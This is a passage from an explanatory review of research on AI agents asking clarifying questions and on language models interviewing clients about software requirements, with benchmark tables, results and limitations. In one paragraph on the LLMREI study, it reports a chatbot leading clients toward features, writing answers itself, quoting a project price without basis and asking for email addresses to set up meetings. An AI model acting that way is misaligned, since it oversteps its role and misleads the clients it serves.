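The researchers then trained a model with 8 billion parameters to ask questions before the agent started work. They rewarded it for questions that did not repeat the description, fitted the particular problem, had an answer and concerned an influential kind of detail. GPT-5, playing the user, answered from the full description. The agent then attempted 250 problems:

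| Who asked the questions | Problems solved | Questions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| The trained model | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, with the full description | 41.6% | 0 |

The trained model matched GPT-5 while asking about 41% fewer questions. It solved three more problems, a lead of 1.2 percentage points that could easily be chance. Its questions recovered three quarters of the success that the agent lost when details were missing and it asked nothing. Error information was the subject of 26.4% of its questions, compared with 10.2% of GPT-5's. When the researchers removed the reward for answerable questions, success fell to 24.4%, little better than asking nothing.

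The number of questions is only a rough measure of the burden on the user, since a single question from GPT-5 nano asked for an entire build process, including the commands and any custom scripts. The trained model was sometimes right to ask nothing, as on one problem where GPT-5 asked only questions that the user could not answer. However, the trained model was worse than GPT-5 at noticing gaps that only someone who understood the code would see.

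All these results come from one agent, and a more capable one might work out more of the missing details from the code.

### Questions before a formal specification

A precise answer can be harder to use than a vague request. Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Eliciting Specifications* using Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical statements and proofs. Each of their 189 tasks required a formal specification with a precondition, which defines the inputs a program may receive, and a postcondition, which defines what must be true of its output. For a program that averages a list of numbers, the precondition might be that the list is not empty.

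In one condition, a model wrote the specification directly from a short description. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4.6 first asked a simulated developer up to three or up to ten questions, then wrote a fuller description in English. The simulated developer, also Claude Sonnet 4.6, had access to the correct specification and tests, but answered in plain language and could not share Lean code. A specification counted as correct only if it was valid Lean and its conditions passed automatic checks.

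| Model that wrote the Lean | Correct without questions | Up to 3 questions | Up to 10 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 59.3% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.8% | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.5% | 64.0% | 60.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.3% | 57.7% | 56.1% |

The largest gain was 6.3 percentage points, or 12 tasks, for GPT-5.6 with up to three questions. It succeeded on 24 tasks it had failed without questions, but failed on 12 it had got right. None of the changes in the table was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, though the gains with GPT-5.6 came close.

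Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse with the extra information partly because it wrote fewer valid Lean specifications, 147 with up to three questions compared with 162 without any. The share of valid specifications that were correct rose from 70% to 74% after the questions, but this did not make up for the drop in valid ones. Its biggest losses were in the postconditions, which suggests that the fuller descriptions were harder to express in Lean.

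Allaham and colleagues caution against crediting the differences to the model that wrote the Lean, because the questions and answers also differed between rows. The experiment also does not show that Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose good questions, since nobody compared them with a fixed list. Some gains may also come from wording that was easier for the checker to handle, because a specification failed if the checker could not reach a verdict.

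### Writing the specification first

Many developers now have an agent write a specification in ordinary language before it writes any code, a practice known as spec-driven development. GitHub's Spec Kit, Amazon's Kiro and OpenSpec are tools for it. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) draws on 99 Reddit posts and comments, the specifications in 266 active public projects, and interviews with 21 practitioners, eight of whom had made such tools.

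Typically, the agent asks questions and drafts the specification, and the developer reads and corrects it. Some developers said this clarified their intentions. One reads each draft asking "is that what I want?", much as a client reacts to a prototype. But their intentions continued to develop as they built.

The developers mostly used specifications for large new features and skipped them for small tasks, bugs and one-off scripts. This fits the rule for asking, because a specification takes time to write and read, and is worth that time only if a misunderstanding would have serious consequences.

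Asking people to confirm a specification is a weak check, because many don't read it in full. Most of the interviewees who used these tools but had not made one read only parts of their specifications or had other agents review them. Those who read every specification in full usually worked in organisations where several people reviewed it together. In the public projects, 98.3% of the specification files with a recorded history had a single author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the comments on specific lines. People may have discussed the specifications elsewhere, but approving one without reading it doesn't confirm that it is right. If the clinic's manager did that, she would miss a line stating that patients can cancel only by phone.

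In a sample of 1,000 specifications classified by a language model, about 78% also included instructions for building the software. Most toolmakers advise against this. Such detail can help an agent, but the specification goes out of date when the code changes, and a later agent may work from the outdated version.

Most of the practitioners said that specifications made agents more reliable, but they could not separate this effect from improvements in the models. One team on Reddit wrote after months of use, "We couldn't prove it improved the code." The researchers recruited partly from online communities devoted to the practice, so they probably heard from more enthusiasts than sceptics. Earlier evidence is thin and includes a study of four projects, a course with 14 students, and developers' evaluations of their own tools.

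In *Spec Kit Agents*, Taghavi and Bhavani (2026) ran a controlled test of adding steps to the method in which the agent checks its specification and plans against the existing code. In 128 runs covering 32 features, the added steps raised a language model's rating of the results by 0.15 on a scale from 1 to 5. On a version of SWE-bench, they raised the success rate by 1.7%, to 58.2%. The agent wrote specifications first both with and without these steps, so the test does not show whether doing so is better than asking for the code directly.

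### What simulated users cannot show

In the experiments by Deng, Vijayvargiya, Allaham and their colleagues, simulated users answered the agent's questions. This lets researchers run hundreds of conversations cheaply and know exactly what the agent failed to find out, but simulated users behave differently from people.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people on τ-bench. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote in much the same style and lacked realistic frustration and ambiguity. Agents therefore succeeded more often with them than with people. Simulated users also gave consistently more positive feedback than people did.

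Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for *Lost in Simulation* and found that simulated users made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too weak on hard ones. Changing the model that played the user could shift an agent's success rate by 9 percentage points, more than the largest gain that Allaham and colleagues found from asking questions. Simulated users were also worse substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English than for other groups.

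Even with more realistic simulated users, these experiments would be limited by their design. Researchers usually start with a complete description and remove parts of it, or give the simulated user the correct solution, so somebody has already put every hidden detail into words. The experiments show how well an agent recovers implicit requirements that the user could state if asked, but not whether it can discover tacit knowledge or a mistaken request. At the clinic, the complete description might say that patients who book late should get a text at once. It would not mention the patients who had tried to ring and failed to get through, because the manager did not know about them.

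Allaham and colleagues propose hiding parts of the solution from the simulated developer and making some of its answers uncertain or inconsistent, to see how quickly the results get worse. They add that only studies with real developers can show whether the method works for people.

Such studies can also measure whether the requester understands what the agent has built. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes one in which developers completed one programming task with Claude Code and another with a tool meant to draw their attention to design decisions, in varying order. The study was designed to compare how well developers thought they understood the agent's work with how well they actually did. A study that uses a simulated user who already has the solution can't measure that difference.

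## Language models as interviewers of clients

Coding agents ask questions about a task that somebody has already set. A language model could also take the analyst's place and interview the clinic's manager before anyone has decided what to build. Researchers have mostly tested such interviewers on people acting as clients or on simulated users.

### A chatbot and 33 student clients

*LLMREI* (Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang, 2025) compared two sets of instructions for GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. The short version was three sentences and told the model to find out everything the client envisioned, one question at a time. The long version added a five-step interview plan and advice on avoiding common mistakes. The researchers also retrained an older model on 50 transcripts of student interviews, but dropped it because it strayed from the interview's purpose and once switched language.

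Students then played the client in 33 typed interviews, 16 with the short version and 17 with the long one. Each student had read a description of either a hair and nail salon that wanted booking software or a ski company with three resorts. The researchers had listed 8 requirements for the salon and 12 for the ski company from these descriptions. The short version found 60.9% of the requirements in full and another 12.8% in part. The long version found fewer, but the difference was not significant.

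Korn and colleagues compared the chatbot's mistakes with those in 18 interviews by students who had taken a course on interviewing mistakes. The numbers were similar, though the chatbot was better at asking which features mattered most and at summarising at the end. However, different people had rated the student interviewers, in an earlier study. Korn and colleagues also do not report how many requirements the students found, so the chatbot's 73.7% cannot be compared with the students' result.

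About 60% of the short version's questions built on the client's answers or introduced new ideas, compared with 43% of the long version's. New ideas can lead a client. The chatbot asked one salon owner whether she would like extra features such as appointment reminders, and the clinic's manager would have said yes to those too. Another student could not describe how a customer would make a booking and asked for help, so the chatbot wrote out the steps itself and the client only had to agree. In other interviews, the chatbot estimated a price for the project without any basis and asked for an email address to arrange a meeting.

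### Details removed from 101 websites

*REQELICITGYM* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test that needs no human clients. Three doctoral students turned 101 existing descriptions of websites into complete lists of requirements. For each website, they wrote a short request that kept the main functions but left out details. A request might mention a search function, for example, without saying what people could search by. The missing details came to 632 implicit requirements, about six per website, on interaction, content or visual style. A simulated user opens with the short request and reveals a missing detail only when a question touches on it.

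In February 2026 the team reported results for seven models released between July 2025 and January 2026. Each could ask up to 20 questions, one at a time. The best, DeepSeek V3.2, found 32% of the implicit requirements, or about two of the six on an average website. GPT-5.2 used nearly all 20 turns in every interview and still found only 13%, while Claude Opus 4.5 stopped after about six turns and found 8%. No model found more than about 1% of the requirements on visual style. The average also varied by type of website, from 5% for online shops to 27% for dashboards.

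Useful questions often came late. The team measured this with a score that gives less credit to later questions:

TKQR = [Σ hᵢ / log₂(i + 1)] ÷ [the highest value the sum could reach]

Here hᵢ is 1 if question i uncovers a new implicit requirement and 0 otherwise. Suppose an interviewer asks five questions about a website with three missing details, and the third and fifth questions each uncover one. The sum is 0.50 + 0.39 = 0.89, the highest possible value is 1 + 0.63 + 0.50 = 2.13, and the score is 0.42. If the first two questions had uncovered those details, the score would have been 0.77. Missing a detail also lowers the score, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the useful questions came late.

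With the plain instructions, scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.35. All seven models scored higher when they reasoned step by step before each question, but they did not reliably find more. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, asked half as many questions, and the share it found fell from 32% to 19%. Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. Its analysis of question types covers 437 turns by GPT-5.2, but the length of that model's interviews implies about 2,000.

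### A checklist of what to ask

In *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation*, GPT-4o's follow-up questions were as clear, relevant and informative as those people wrote, and better when its instructions described a common interviewing mistake to avoid. In May 2026, Jin, Jin and colleagues, in *From Chat to Interview*, used GPT-5.1 to run this method and both versions of Korn's chatbot on the website test. They also tested their own interviewer, OntoAgent, which works from an ontology, a structured list of the things analysts ask about.

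The ontology is a tree with three levels. Experts chose the top level, which consists of interaction, content and style. A language model filled in the lower levels by reading other website descriptions. For example, it might put "search" under interaction, and filters and sorting rules under "search", each with a question to ask. OntoAgent first ranks the branches by how well they fit the client's request, and ranks the remaining questions again after each answer. If the client says that the site needs no login, it drops every question about logins. After several fruitless questions on one of the top branches, it asks whether the client has any other requirements of that kind, and abandons the branch if the client has none.

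| Interviewer, all with GPT-5.1 | Implicit requirements found | Interaction | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 13% | 19% | 13% | under 1% |
| Korn's long version | 38% | 56% | 50% | 5% |
| Korn's short version | 39% | 59% | 51% | 9% |
| Instructions naming a mistake | 52% | 70% | 65% | 17% |
| OntoAgent | 69% | 74% | 64% | 55% |

The first row matches GPT-5.2's results in the earlier paper exactly, so the team may have copied it instead of running GPT-5.1 again. Even without that row, the table shows that models of that generation could find more than the 32% from February. The choice of model mattered less than it had seemed. With OntoAgent, six other models found between 55% and 68%, and DeepSeek V3.2, which had done best under plain instructions, came last.

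Nearly all of OntoAgent's lead over the next-best method came from style. The team built the tree only from websites outside the test, but those websites came from the same collection, and the tree's three main branches are the categories that the doctoral students had used to sort the missing details. An interviewer that works through all three is bound to ask about colours. The clinic's analyst had no such tree, and one built from website descriptions would probably not include a question about what happens when the phone line is busy. Six students who played the salon and ski clients rated OntoAgent's effectiveness at 5.87 out of 7, against 5.11 for the next-best method, but ratings from six people who had read a role description are weak evidence about real clients.

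The available results for newer models come from other tasks. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) had agents operate a computer for simulated people who left some requirements unsaid. On information-finding tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model did so in more than 5%. Of the models' 609 questions, only 24% were about something the person had left out.

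In *τ-Rec-Books*, Narasimhan and Narasimhan (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol and three other recent models on recommending a book. When the simulated reader stated every requirement at the start, the models succeeded 97.5% of the time. When the reader stated one requirement and gave the rest only if asked, they succeeded 75.6% of the time, mostly because they did not ask. Once the researchers told them to ask, every model succeeded at least 93.1% of the time. Choosing a book is simpler than commissioning software, but the result suggests that current models often fail to ask questions even when they are able to.

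### Unsaid or impossible to say

In these tests, as in the experiments on clarifying questions, somebody has already put every missing detail into words. In the terms that Ferrari and colleagues used for tacit knowledge, a requirement k that the website researchers removed satisfies

relevant(k) ∧ accessible to client(k) ∧ expressible by client(k) ∧ ¬articulated by client(k)

Clients know some requirements that they could state but have not yet stated. Tacit knowledge, such as the surveyor's gut feeling about a ship, is different because the client cannot express it. Korn's students had their requirements on a page, and the simulated user has a written list, so both tests measure only whether the interviewer raises the right topic.

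The website test would even discourage an interviewer from doing as the clinic's analyst did and questioning the client's explanation of the problem. The simulated user has instructions to say it does not care about any topic missing from its list. If cancellation were not on the list, an interviewer who asked how patients cancel would earn no credit and be told that the user did not care.

Jin and colleagues checked the simulated user against people. They replayed the interviewers' 555 turns from 33 interviews to it and compared what it revealed with what the human client had revealed. Agreement was 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The simulated user revealed too much in 8% of cases and too little in 13%. The interviews were again about the salon (15) and the ski company (18), the same numbers as in Korn's study. The paper calls the human clients real users, but they were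 playing roles, so the check shows only that the simulated user behaves like a person given a role description.

The word "tacit" can obscure this problem. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025) describes an agent that questioned simulated employees and recovered 94.9% of the information it sought. The researchers had written descriptions of database tables and divided pieces of them among the employees. Scattered knowledge is a real difficulty in large organisations, but each of these employees could state their piece.

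Simulated clients can also be too helpful. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 15.3% of people's messages were short, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's when it played a user. In *PersonaCUABench*, 78% of the simulated people's answers added details that were not in the task, and 9% contradicted it. Four of them said 2025 or 2026 when asked which year they meant, although the website had data for 2024, and the agent failed all four times. Human interviewers may also find simulated clients easier to interview. In *A Retrieval-Augmented Automated Stakeholder for Requirements Elicitation Education* (Binkhonain and Alharbi, 2026), 69 students interviewed either lecturers playing clients or a simulated client. The students found the simulated client less realistic, but asked it better questions and identified its features more completely.

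Narasimhan and Narasimhan test a situation closer to that of a client who cannot explain what they need. In their hardest condition, the reader never states some requirements, and the agent has to infer them from which books the reader accepts or rejects. Agents succeeded only 28.3% of the time, and they often failed because they recommended a book without first proposing it to the reader. When the researchers told them to propose it first, they did about as well as a simple program that proposes popular books. A program that used each rejection to rule out possible requirements solved 129 of 135 such tasks. An analyst learns from a client's reactions to a prototype in a similar way, but the simulated reader's reactions are always right and a real client's may not be.

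### Requirements that nobody planted

Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions*, asked 26 students and professionals to write five requirements each for a new program for writing code. GPT-4o then reworded the requirements, using what each person had said about their background. Participants said that 43% of the 130 reworded requirements added something they had not mentioned but considered important, and they found errors in 5%.

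People only had to recognise what they wanted, as with a prototype, so this may work where a direct question would fail. But the participants might have remembered some of these points if they had tried again on their own, and nobody tested that. Agreeing with a suggestion is also weak evidence of a need, as with the health apps that people redesigned with an AI tool. The more experienced participants found six of the seven errors, perhaps because beginners were less able to notice them.

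In *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues, 2026), people conducted 12 interviews, each about an hour long, at the cybersecurity company eSentire. A system called LENS then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to read the transcripts. It first extracted the requirements people had stated. At its best setting it missed none, but 27% of those it listed were wrong, mostly because it treated remarks that some work was manual as requests to automate it. LENS then combined the transcripts with a list of the company's software tools to propose latent requirements, meaning plausible uses of software that nobody had asked for. One proposal was to transcribe and screen recorded calls, because managers spent two hours a month per analyst listening to them.

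Two of the company's experts rated 104 such proposals. On average they thought 75% would save time, but one expected a large saving from 57% of them and the other from 27%. About half of their comments were that a proposal lacked technical detail, and 16% were that the company's tools could not do what it described. The researchers present the ratings as opinions about usefulness and the proposals as topics for further discussion, so a latent requirement in this sense is an idea that might match a need.

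If the clinic's manager says in a transcript that patients can cancel only by phone and that mornings are terrible, LENS might well propose cancellation by text. It would miss the emergency slots, because she never mentioned them. For unmentioned habits like keeping those slots free, *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) suggests having a model infer the steps behind experts' decisions from the decisions themselves. A model given the clinic's diary might find that two slots a day stay empty until someone urgent rings, and an analyst could then ask why.

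### Reaching more people

Korn and colleagues expect chatbots to be most useful when there are many people to interview. An analyst can question a manager and a few receptionists, but not 1,000 ship surveyors. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) describes 15 studies in which AI interviewers questioned 450 people in all.

Chatbot interviews also seem to produce usable material. Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 university students to a typed interview with either a trained but inexpert person or a chatbot. The interviews took about the same time, but the chatbot asked more than twice as many questions and got about 65% more text. Individual answers to the human interviewers were somewhat longer, and only students interviewed by the chatbot skipped questions. *AInterviewer* (2026), which describes the software, reports that answers to the human interviewers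 were also rated slightly more specific (3.8 against 3.5 out of 5), but the difference was not significant. The interviews were not about software, and more text does not necessarily contain more requirements.

A model can also help a human interviewer. In *AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (2026), untrained engineers used a model that wrote their script and kept track of it during the interview. Raters preferred these scripts to human-written ones. The engineers covered more of the script but fewer topics than a group with classroom training and no model. Covering fewer topics is a common drawback of working from a fixed list.

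Korn and colleagues would still have people conduct sensitive or complex interviews, partly because a typed conversation loses tone of voice and hesitation. In a chat window, the physician's ten-second pause before restating his goal would have looked like slow typing. Korn and colleagues also worry about what happens to the interview data, which matters more when the people interviewed are patients. The clinic could run the model on its own computers, as Guven and colleagues did.

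The clinic could then have a chatbot message each of the 30 absent patients and ask what happened. Unlike a questionnaire, the chatbot could follow up "I couldn't make it" by asking whether the patient had tried to cancel, and how. Several patients would probably mention the busy phone line within a day. Patients who don't want to admit they forgot might still give another reason, and the six or so with out-of-date numbers would not get the message.
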